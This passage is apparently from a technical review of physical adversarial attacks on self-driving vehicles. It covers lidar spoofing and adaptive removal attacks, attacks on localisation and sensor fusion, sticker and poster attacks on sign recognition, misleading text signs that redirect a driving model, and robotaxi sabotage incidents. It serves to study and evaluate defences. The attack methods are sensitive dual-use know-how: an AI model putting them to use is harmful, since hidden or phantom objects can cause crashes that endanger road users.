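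Timing randomisation gives less protection against flooding, because false pulses are always arriving, whenever the receive window opens. On the Livox Horizon, the high-frequency removal attack displaced 80% of the points in the attacked sector. In an outdoor test, it made five real cars disappear from the output of one of Apollo's detectors for more than 10 seconds.

To see whether missed detections would cause crashes, Sato and colleagues ran Apollo in a simulator. The simulated car approached another car at 40 km/h, and they ran the attack 10 times from each starting distance. With the RoboSense Helios, a lidar that randomises its timing, the car crashed in every run if the attack began 17 metres away or more. With the fingerprinting XT32 it never crashed, although the attack had fooled detectors tested alone in up to 32% of cases. Presumably the tracker kept following the other car through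 the missed detections.

The result for the XT32 is encouraging but limited. Ten runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of 26%. The attack also always began within 20 metres, so the tracker had plenty of time to register the other car first. An attack that hid the car from the start would be a harder test.

A more elaborate fingerprint would be harder to match, but eye-safety limits cap the total light a lidar may emit. If N pulses split the power for one measurement equally, the range falls to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value, so using four pulses instead of one would roughly halve it.

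### Tests at driving speed

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, attacked the lidar on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. In earlier experiments, the target had moved at no more than 5 km/h relative to the attacker. The car drove along a straight, flat private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A human was driving, so the experiment measured the detectors' output and not how an automated car would have reacted.

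The researchers also developed an adaptive form of high-frequency removal to defeat fingerprinting. It concentrates the pulses in the part of each scan that covers the target, so some pair is more likely to match the expected gap. The attacker needs a rough idea of where the lidar is pointing but doesn't have to predict each pulse. In a stationary test, the adaptive attack removed 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector on the XT32, the lidar that had prevented every simulated crash. The original attack had removed at most about 20%. Outdoors, the adaptive attack hid a real car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. A lidar that passes a test against one published attack may still fail against a version adapted to it.

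The driving tests used high-frequency removal on the Livox Horizon and the adaptive version on the Hesai AT128, another fingerprinting lidar. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures with the attack running are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
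| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The evidence for the Horizon is strong. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never with it. The car needs the last 20 metres to brake, so it is too late if the detector first finds the pedestrian within that distance.

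The attack on the AT128 clearly worked beyond 50 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, however, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time with or without an attack, so these frames provide no evidence that the attack had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's signal. A reliable result would matter most at this range, because a car travelling at 60 km/h that detects a pedestrian at 30 metres has about 0.6 seconds to start braking. It would require a detector that consistently finds the pedestrian when there is no attack.

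The team also attacked a vehicle that was driving itself, using the open-source system Autoware.ai and the older VLP-32c lidar. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under high-frequency removal, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In another demonstration, at 15 km/h, a phantom wall stopped the vehicle for as long as the attack lasted. The test site and safety concerns kept the speeds low. The attacks succeeded at the system level, but the lidar had neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting, and the researchers report no crash rate over repeated runs. The high-speed tests used newer lidars, but the software was not driving the vehicle.

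### Losing the vehicle's position

Many self-driving vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. The software shifts and rotates each new scan until it lines up with a stored map or with earlier scans. If an attacker changes enough of the scan, the best fit may give the wrong position. The vehicle could then drift out of its lane even if it detected every car and pedestrian correctly.

Some places are much more vulnerable than others. On a street lined with buildings, the scan has distinctive features in every direction, and an attacker can disturb only some of them. In an open area, a single building may provide nearly all the useful points. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, developed a score for this. The software corrects its estimate of position and heading in steps:

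H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ  and  δT = H⁻¹b

Jᵢ describes how the mismatch at point i changes as the estimate moves, b combines the remaining mismatches, and δT is the correction. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix H measures how firmly the scan fixes the estimate in its weakest direction. If that eigenvalue is close to zero, the inverse of H is very large in that direction, so small mismatches can cause a large jump in the estimate. The score is high where the points that matter most for the weakest direction are close enough together for one device to disturb them all.

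In simulation, Nagata and colleagues tried high-frequency removal from 200 random positions and caused an average error of 1.1 metres. When they used the score to choose the position, the error was 14.1 metres. A test with randomly placed attackers would have greatly underestimated the danger, as with random noise on traffic-sign images.

They then attacked a real ground vehicle and compared three localisation programs. Removal caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres, and injecting a false wall caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. The headline figure of at least 4.2 metres for all three programs applies only to removal. Even the smallest error, 2.8 metres, far exceeds the drift of about 0.3 metres that takes a car on a local road onto the lane line. Injection had generally been more harmful than removal in simulation. The results may have reversed on the real vehicle because the attackers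 could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 rows.

The set-up favoured the attacker because the lidar, a VLP-32c, had its range limited to 50 metres and the programs used no satellite positioning or motion sensors. The errors are in the calculated path, so they don't show how far off course a vehicle steering by it would have gone. Nagata and colleagues recommend motion sensors and pulse fingerprinting as defences, but the adaptive attack on the XT32 suggests that fingerprinting based on timing alone may not be enough.

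### Getting the real echo back

Flooding a lidar leaves the real echo in the raw signal, but the lidar normally keeps only the highest peak. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) keep the full waveform, a record of how the brightness changes during the receive window.

One defense against lidar spoofing relies on lidars that measure in several directions at once. The attacker's light spreads over the whole sensor, so the same false pulses appear at the same moments in every receiver. Real echoes arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances. A neural network marks the false pulses, and the software removes them and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak.

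On synthetic data, the network put 83% to 90% of the points within half a metre of their true positions. Averaging across the receivers and subtracting the result recovered at most 45%. When the simulated lidar measured in only one direction at a time, the network's figures fell to 68% on one dataset and 73% on the other, so the defence depends partly on the hardware.

Yoshida and colleagues then attacked a lidar that they had developed with a manufacturer. Detectors found almost nothing without the defence, but with it the best detector recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% in driving scenes, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h. In the stationary scenes, the detectors did about as well as they had without an attack. The driving scenes have no attack-free recording for comparison, so the detector might have missed some of the other 27% even without an attack.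 The physical tests used a standard high-frequency removal attack. A manufacturer would also have to test against an attacker who knows about the network and shapes the pulses to look like echoes.

The chip described by Nonaka and colleagues checks for false light before the lidar calculates a distance. Each measurement uses a pair of pulses with a random gap, as in existing fingerprinting, but also with a random ratio of brightness. The chip's design accepts a returning pair only if both values are close to what the lidar sent:

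|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ  and  |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

Δt is the time gap between the two pulses the lidar sends, and r is their brightness ratio. Hats mark measured values, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. Both pulses bounce off the same surface, so a dark coat weakens them equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. An attacker who matches the gap by sending many pulses still has to match the ratio.

In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of the measurements survived the attack, compared with none when the researchers turned the brightness check off. This is a share of measurements, so it isn't comparable with the 73% of vehicles in the waveform study. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser powers and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than on the chip itself. They worked indoors and tested only the original flooding attack, not the adaptive one that defeats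 fingerprints based on timing.

### Objects that mislead without a laser

Fingerprinting does not work against deceptive objects, because their echoes are genuine. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of 19 physical attacks on lidar, includes attacks that use reflective or specially shaped objects. A mirror can deflect the laser beam, so that the lidar receives no echo or plots a reflected object behind the mirror. An adversarial shape returns normal echoes, but in an arrangement that the neural network misinterprets.

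Designing such a shape resembles designing a sticker. Guesmi and Shafique describe the general problem as moving each point xᵢ of an object by a small amount δᵢ to minimise

L = L_adv + λL_per

L_adv falls as the detector's error grows, L_per measures how far the points have moved, and λ balances the two. To hide the object, the attacker has to make every box the detector proposes either score too low or miss the object's true position.

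Moving lidar points freely is much easier in a computer than on a road, where each point has to lie on the path of a laser beam and on the surface of something solid. The beams strike different parts of an adversarial object as the car approaches, so its shape has to work from many distances and angles, as a printed pattern does. A small object may also fall between the lidar's widely spaced rows and return no points until the car is closer.

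An attacker may not need a specially shaped object. The detectors that reported a car from 10 points might also mistake some ordinary roadside objects for cars, although Sato and colleagues tested them only on thinned-out scans of cars. A fair test would therefore include a control, such as a plain object of the same size, like the grey patch in camera tests.

### When the sensors disagree

A camera may catch a deceived lidar's errors, but only if the camera itself is reliable. According to Guesmi and Shafique, sensor fusion assumes that at least one sensor usually will be. This assumption is reasonable for many ordinary faults, but less so for attacks, because an attacker can choose which sensor to disable and when.

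Suppose a late-fusion system's camera detector misses 5% of pedestrians, its lidar detector misses 4%, and these errors are independent. If the software accepts a pedestrian reported by either sensor, it misses 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%. If it requires both, it misses 8.8%. If an attacker blinds the lidar, the system misses 5% of pedestrians under the first rule, 25 times as many as before, and all of them under the second.

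If the car accepts any object that either sensor reports, an attacker can make it brake by creating a phantom object in one sensor's data. Real systems use more complicated rules, but they still have to resolve disagreements between sensors. The UN's cybersecurity rule for vehicles advises comparing data from different sources. This can reveal a problem, but it doesn't always show which sensor is right.

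An early-fusion system may have no explicit rule for weighting its sensors that a tester can inspect, because its network learns from training examples how much to rely on each one. If both sensors worked properly in nearly all of those examples, the network may not have learned to handle the failure of one. A tester can check this by removing or corrupting each input in turn and measuring how many objects the network still detects.

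Sato and colleagues argue that fusion is far from sufficient as a defence, because the most automated vehicles rely so heavily on lidar. Their crash test doesn't settle the matter, because the vehicle's detector, as they describe it, grouped lidar points into clusters with no camera to check the result. Their case against relying on several lidars is stronger, because lidars that scan the same area interfere with each other, so each part of the scene is likely to depend on just one of them.

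Flooding leaves a distinctive scatter of random points, which software should be able to recognise. The fusion system could then ignore the lidar in that sector and slow the vehicle down. A test of such a system should measure how quickly it detects the attack and whether the camera is good enough to take over, both by day and at night.

### Deceiving both sensors, or breaking them

An attacker can sometimes fool a check that compares camera and lidar data by adding false lidar points, without tampering with the camera. A camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so a box around a car in the image corresponds to a long pyramid of space extending from the lens. False lidar points anywhere in that pyramid line up with the box. If the real car is 40 metres away and the false points are at 10 metres, the software may conclude that the car is dangerously close. False points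 behind the real car could make it seem a safe distance away.

According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles*, false points placed this way got past a check that normally catches points that don't match the camera image. In principle, software could also compare sizes, since a car at 10 metres looks about four times as wide as the same car at 40 metres. Cosmos' *Warning* mentions two other remedies, 3D cameras and data from nearby vehicles. A 3D camera would provide a separate measurement of distance, which an ordinary camera lacks.

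A single object can also be used to attack both the camera and the lidar, because changing its shape alters both its outline and shading in the image and the points it returns to the lidar. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) optimised the shapes of solid objects to evade both detectors at once. The attack needs no laser, aiming or synchronisation, and it undermines the assumption that the two sensors fail independently.

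Testers can learn a lot about fusion by injecting sensor faults, without designing an attack. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents FADE, a tool that injects camera and lidar faults into Baidu Apollo while it drives in a simulator. FADE searches for faults that lead to safety violations. For each fault, it generates a set of driving scenarios, then repeatedly selects and develops the most promising ones. This search can find combinations of fault and traffic that a fixed list of scenarios would miss.

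A manufacturer needs adversarial tests as well as fault injection. Disabling a camera or dropping lidar points at random can show which sensor the system depends on, but not how the system handles false data that look consistent, such as lidar points placed inside a camera bounding box.

Testers also need to attack the sensors together, because results from separate tests are hard to combine. The printed pattern that Zhao and colleagues used to hide a stop sign from a camera worked better at 20 to 25 metres than at 10 to 15. The adaptive lidar attack on the AT128 was most convincing beyond 50 metres. Even if both attacks could hide the same object, they might rarely succeed in the same frames, and a system that accepts a detection from either sensor would still detect the object in the other frames. Multiplying the attacks' average success rates would give the wrong rate of joint success,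 because both rates change with distance. Testers have to run both attacks during the same approach to the object and record the fused system's output for each frame.

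## From a fooled detector to a wrong manoeuvre

Even a complete record of the frames in which a detector failed doesn't show what the car did. A car may still stop correctly for a sign that its detector missed in most frames, because a few correct detections at the right distance can be enough. Most published attack success rates are averages over frames. A few experiments that traced the errors to the driver's display or the car's movements show that these averages can be badly misleading.

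### Four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these experiments on production cars, testing hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't reveal which four, but all are on a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Each car reads signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, giving five functions to attack.

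Wang, Xie and colleagues used RP2, SIB and FTE, the three sticker and poster attacks whose developers had shown that a printed hiding pattern could transfer to other detectors. They made each pattern twice, once with YOLOv5 as the surrogate and once with Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and asked the original researchers for advice. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5% of frames for RP2 (published figure 63.5%), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%), so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results that followed.

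A driver took each car past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of an empty car park in bright sunshine. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit on passing it, which is when the driver needed the information. This is a system-level measure of the display only, and the experiment did not test whether a car would brake by itself.

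Every car displayed the ordinary signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5, succeeded in all three, both on the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors in the original papers. RP2 worked on one car despite having the lowest transfer rate in those papers (18.9%), while FTE, which had the highest (89.8%), never worked.

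The 6.67% does not measure an attacker's chance of success. Three runs are too few to establish a rate for any one combination, and an attacker who could test patterns on the vulnerable car would choose one that worked. Only two of the four cars recognised stop signs, and one of those two was vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count every car sold by the five brands on the list, including the brand they didn't test, and assume that a brand's other models behave like the one in the experiment, so the true share could be much smaller.

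### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car and showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run, and cleared it only when they passed that place. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker, by contrast, typically drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it.

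This kind of memory makes a hiding attack much harder, because one second of clear detection anywhere on the approach can put the sign on the display. It makes an appearing attack easier for the same reason.

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failures. The fourth car had no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Perhaps the commercial detectors differ so much from the academic ones that most patterns had little effect on them. The researchers couldn't check this, because the cars display only the sign and not the detector's output for each frame.

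### From frames to a whole approach

Wang, Xie and colleagues expressed the effect of memory in two formulas that testers can apply to ordinary frame-by-frame results. Suppose the car stores a sign once the detector has seen it for a time t. At speed v the car covers vt in that time, so an approach of length d contains m = d/(vt) windows in which the sign could enter memory. A hiding attack has to succeed in every window, so if the windows are independent, its chance of success is the product of its success rates in each one.

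Testers usually measure success in a number of distance bands, n, which don't match the windows. Each band contains m/n windows on average, so the formula raises the success rate in band i, written fᵢ, to the power m/n:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every window, so its chance of success is

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

Against the YOLOv2 detector, a printed RP2 stop sign had success rates of 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% in six bands from 0 to 30 metres. The mean is 56.8%. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) with t = 1 second, the exponent is 30/(6 × 13.4 × 1), or 0.373. The product of the six rates is 0.0065, and 0.0065 to the power 0.373 is about 0.15. The attack would therefore hide the sign on only about 15% of approaches, mainly because its success rates were so low between 5 and 15 metres.

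The published figure for this attack is 6.6%, because the researchers averaged over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. A shorter t means more windows and more chances for the attack to fail. With t = 0.5 seconds, the 15% falls to about 2%. (The formula alone, averaged over the same speeds and times, gives about 4.9%. The researchers also averaged the rates of neighbouring bands when a window covered more than one, which probably accounts for the difference.)

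Speed matters just as much. At the 5 mph of the car-park test, the same 30 metres contain about 13 one-second windows instead of two, and SysHA for this sign drops to roughly 0.001%. If the formula is even approximately right, hiding attacks were far less likely to succeed in the car-park test than they would be in ordinary traffic, and a pattern that failed in the car park might still work at 30 mph.

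The researchers recalculated the results of all three attacks, first on the detector each attack was designed for and then on six others.

| Attack | Mean over frames, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Mean over frames, six other detectors | SysHA, six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

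Oddly, RP2 and FTE have a higher SysHA on detectors they were not designed for. Presumably one or two of the six detectors missed the sign for almost the whole approach, which would raise the average a lot.

The formulas can also reverse a comparison between attacks. By frame success rate on its own detector, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. But its SysHA was 45.1% and its SysAA was 87.6%, and the gap was wider on the six other detectors, where SysHA was 12.4% and SysAA was 64.2%. SIB's nested poster design also looks less useful by SysAA than by frame success. Adding it to RP2 raised average frame success by 22 points but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

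### The ordinary sign as a control

The RP2 figures have another problem, unrelated to memory. They also appear in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same laboratory that included footage of an ordinary stop sign. The table shows how often YOLOv2 missed each sign.

| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | RP2 sign missed |
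|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |

The detector never found the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, so the misses there can't be attributed to the attack. It found the RP2 sign slightly more often than the ordinary one between 10 and 20 metres. If an ordinary stop sign were scored in the same way as the attack, its "success rate" over these six bands would be 49.6%, only 7 points below RP2's 56.8%. Over the full 45 metres filmed, RP2's headline rate is 71.2%, and the ordinary sign's would be about 66%.

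SysHA is less affected by this mistake. The ordinary sign scores zero because the detector always finds it within 10 metres. But the formula defines d as the distance at which the detector can find an ordinary sign, and for YOLOv2 that is nearer 20 metres than 30. Reducing d from 30 metres to 20 hardly changes SysHA, because the two distance bands this removes have rates of almost 100%, but it lowers the mean from 56.8% to about 35%.

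### Are the windows independent?

Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one window is independent of success in the next. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time in each of five windows. If the windows are independent, a hiding attack succeeds in all five on 3% of approaches, and an appearing attack with the same rates succeeds in at least one on 97%. If the attack instead works in every window when the sun is behind the car and in none when it isn't, both kinds of attack succeed on 50% of approaches. If the pattern always fails between 10 and 15 metres, a hiding attack never succeeds. The average over frames could be the same in all these cases.

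The car-park results offer a little evidence. At 5 mph, a pattern that succeeded independently in 90% of one-second windows would hide the sign over 30 metres on only 24% of approaches, and on three approaches in a row about 1.4% of the time. So the two patterns that worked in every run either were close to perfect at every distance or had strongly linked results from one window to the next. The 28 failures don't help settle the matter, because a product of many moderate rates would also be close to zero.

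Independence is least plausible when t is short. A camera running at 20 frames per second records a frame every 0.05 seconds, and a car at 30 mph moves only 67 centimetres between frames. With t = 0.05 seconds, the formula treats the near-identical frames of one approach as 45 separate trials and gives RP2 a chance of success of about 5 in 10¹⁷. The published averages include such values, so they probably understate how often a hiding attack would succeed.

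A tester who has video of each approach doesn't need the assumption, because they can count the approaches on which the detector never saw the sign for long enough to store it. This takes many more drives than measuring the rate in each band once, but it measures the quantity that matters.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also state as a theorem that SysAA is never lower than SysHA when the two attacks have the same success rates. This is true only if the sign is visible for at least t, so that m is 1 or more. With the same rate f in every band, SysHA is f^m and SysAA is 1 − (1 − f)^m. When m is at least 1, SysHA is at most f and SysAA is at least f, so the theorem holds. It also holds when the rates differ between bands. But if the sign is visible for only half of t and f is 50%, SysHA is 71% and SysAA is 29%. The error in the published proof is treating f and 1 − f, each raised to the power d/(nvt),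 as probabilities that add up to 1, which they do only when the exponent is 1.

The exception could matter on real roads. If a bend or a parked lorry hides a sign until the last moment, the car may not have time to store it in memory, whether the sign is real or false.

### What the tracker does with missed frames

The sign memory in these cars serves a driver display. In a car that drives itself, the first protection against missed detections is often the tracker, which starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it after several consecutive misses. To measure how much protection this gives, Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs with the RP2, SIB and FTE patterns, filmed them on a roadside approach from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often four detectors found them in each distance band. They then simulated a car with a standard tracker, a planner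 from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The simulation removed stop-sign detections at the measured rates.

The attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average. But in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car never ran the attacked stop sign in conditions where it stopped for an ordinary one. The attacks had too little effect at the distances that mattered for stopping. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, the SIB pattern reduced YOLOv3's detection rate only from 100% to 90.4%, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car had to start braking.

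This result depends on how hard the car can brake. Stopping from 30 mph in 15 metres takes a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. A further test with FTE at 35 mph also included gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared. With gentler braking, the car ran the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, it still never ran the sign. A car that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the sign, where the attacks work better.

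The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work between the farthest point at which a detector normally finds the sign and the last point at which the car can still stop. They also changed the mix of sign sizes used in the optimisation. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally, but a car spends most of its approach far from the sign. For a simple camera, the number of frames in which the sign appears s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s².

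With both changes, RP2 and FTE made the car run the sign in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. The average success rate over frames rose much less, from 55% to 73%. FTE's pattern for YOLOv5 succeeded in 100% of runs at 35 mph and 80% at 30 mph, but in only 10% at 25 mph, even after an extra adjustment to the pattern. A manufacturer that tested only the original attacks would have concluded that its tracker protected the car from them, and would have missed that a modest change to the attacks could still make the car run the sign.

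The simulation also treated misses as independent, because it dropped detections separately for each frame. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses any given six in a row is under 5%. But real misses tend to come in runs, which makes a tracker more likely to lose the sign. The figure of zero for the original attacks may therefore be too low.

It also doesn't extend to other objects. When the team put a pedestrian in a T-shirt with an existing adversarial pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. With a redesigned pattern, that rose to 82%. The comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the detector's normal failures may have caused some of these collisions.

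A tracker can hinder appearing attacks, whereas sign memory helps them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design posters that people see as logos or graffiti but a detector classifies as traffic signs. The posters succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two production cars. This result is consistent with the memory formulas, which predict a high success rate for a good appearing attack, although the cars and patterns differ from those in the hiding tests.

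In a simulated self-driving system, the posters caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while earlier "appearing" attacks never did. Those earlier attacks presumably included SIB's, since the researchers used it for comparison elsewhere. SIB has a SysAA of 87.6% on its own detector. An attack that succeeds only briefly may be enough to fool a car that stores signs, but it must succeed for longer to fool a tracker that waits for several consecutive detections.

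### Rules, controllers and planners

Later modules can also stop an error. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, exactly as competitors had submitted them to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. They assumed an attacker who knew the parameters of each program's neural network but could not change the program's GPS readings or code.

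Patches designed to make the car stop worked on all three programs. With TCP, the car drove past a patch of random noise and a patch optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting, so the stop was a response to the attack patch's specific pattern rather than to any strange object on the road. Three repeats gave the same result.

Patches designed to steer the car fooled the networks in the driving programs TCP and NEAT but did not change where the cars went. On a straight road, TCP's network aimed left towards the opposite lane, but the car stayed in its own lane. Both programs compare the network's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards the GPS point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the same patch drove the car out of its lane.

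NEAT still followed its turn with the rule switched off, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering commands. But when the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant false direction, the controller passed the error on, and only the GPS rule kept the car in its lane. They calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

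The GPS rule was designed to keep the car on its route, so it doesn't prevent unnecessary stops. An attacker who knew the rule's threshold could also presumably look for a smaller deviation that was still dangerous. The researchers tested only two locations, and none of the three programs used lidar, so the results are better evidence of which modules matter than of how often a modern robotaxi would resist an attack.

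Without such rules, errors pass straight through. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested a small robot car that follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A network looks at the camera image and picks a point to steer towards, and a simple controller turns the wheels accordingly. There is no tracker, map or second sensor. In normal driving, the steering differed from its average by 0.018 on the car's control scale. The researchers ran each attack ten times and measured the same difference:

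| Disturbance | Steering deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018 |
| Random noise added to the image | 0.196 |
| One-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 0.272 |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 |
| Ten-step gradient attack (PGD) | 0.419 |

The noise result suggests that disturbing the image in any way causes a good part of the effect. The two gradient attacks made very large changes to the image inside the car's software, up to about a fifth of the full brightness range. The ten-step attack also ran on the car's own computer and cut its frame rate by 68.5%, so slower reactions may have added to the steering error. The projected lines are the only attack in the table that doesn't require access to the software. The researchers didn't measure how far the car left its path or whether it hit anything. They cite Wang, Luo and colleagues as a reason to test whole vehicles.

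A later module can make an error larger. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked with an Audi Q8 at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. They altered the 97 numbers that the path-prediction program takes as input, such as the car's speed, the curve of the lane and the positions of nearby vehicles, and left the sensors alone. Without an attack, the predicted path ended less than 10 centimetres from the correct position. A ten-step gradient attack that changed each number by at most 0.05 increased the error to between 5 and 8 metres.

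A limit of 0.05 allows small errors in some numbers and large ones in others, because their units differ. It means 5 centimetres for the position of another car, but if the program measures lane curvature in the usual inverse metres, it can turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. It's also unclear whether any sticker or laser could produce the combination of errors that the attack needs. The predictions never reached the Audi's controls, so no module could correct them, and the experiment can't show where the car would have gone.

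Systems that read text can choose a wrong manoeuvre without making a detection error. In the DriveLM experiments with misleading signs, a sign reading "Turn left" led the model to choose a turn across a pedestrian crossing. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, such signs can override the model's caution even when it still recognises the pedestrians. A test that scored only object detection would miss this kind of failure.

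### Attacks on vehicles in service

Researchers have fooled the sign recognition of several production cars. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone outside research using a computed adversarial pattern against a vehicle on the road. People have deliberately interfered with robotaxis, but by much simpler means.

The clearest case of a perception attack used a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records that Jason Carr, who makes online videos, wore the shirt to make Waymo's driverless cars stop. According to CarExpert, the cars drove on when he walked away or covered it. Some viewers objected that the cars were only stopping for a pedestrian in the road, so he repeated the test from the pavement. This was an appearing attack on a deployed system, but it needed no optimisation, and a human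 driver might also hesitate at a realistic stop sign beside the road.

In other cases the sensors may not have been fooled. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a campaign by Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the expansion of robotaxis, whose members stopped the cars with traffic cones. The cones were real, so a car that stays still because of one may have perceived it correctly. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* reports that in 2026, residents of a dead-end street put a plastic children's road sign at the entrance to keep out a stream of empty Waymo cars, and eight of them got stuck trying to turn around. The cars may have misread the toy sign or simply treated it as an obstacle.

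All of these incidents made cars stop or get stuck, and none hid an object from them. That fits the experiments, in which false stops were generally easier to cause than missed signs or wrong turns. It may also be because the people involved wanted to make a point or keep cars away.

Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, argues that hiding a stop sign has limited effect in practice because a self-driving car would still sense crossing traffic and brake. This is plausible at an open junction, but it depends on the car detecting the other vehicle in time, and pedestrians and cyclists are harder to detect than lorries. He also writes that misleading text signs are not necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet, since the experiments used research models.

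The lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence that attacks hiding real objects are rare than that attacks creating phantom ones are. A robotaxi that stops for no reason blocks the road, and people film it. If a sticker hid a stop sign from the car's detector at an empty junction, probably nobody would notice, and the car's log would show an ordinary missed detection unless someone went back to look at the sign.

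## Adversarial policies in games

Stickers, lasers and misleading signs all change what a sensor receives. An attacker who shares an environment with a trained system can also make it fail just by behaving in a certain way. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and an adversarial policy is one trained to cause such failures. Most of the evidence comes from games, where the rules define the legal actions and every contest has a clear result, so researchers can count wins over hundreds or thousands of trials.

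### Freezing the victim

The method starts with a finished agent, the victim, whose parameters no longer change. To its opponent, a frozen victim is just another part of the environment, like the floor or the ball, because it responds to each situation with fixed probabilities. The two-player game becomes a one-player problem, which the attacker can solve by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an agent tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, define the attacker's goal as finding the policy π that maximises

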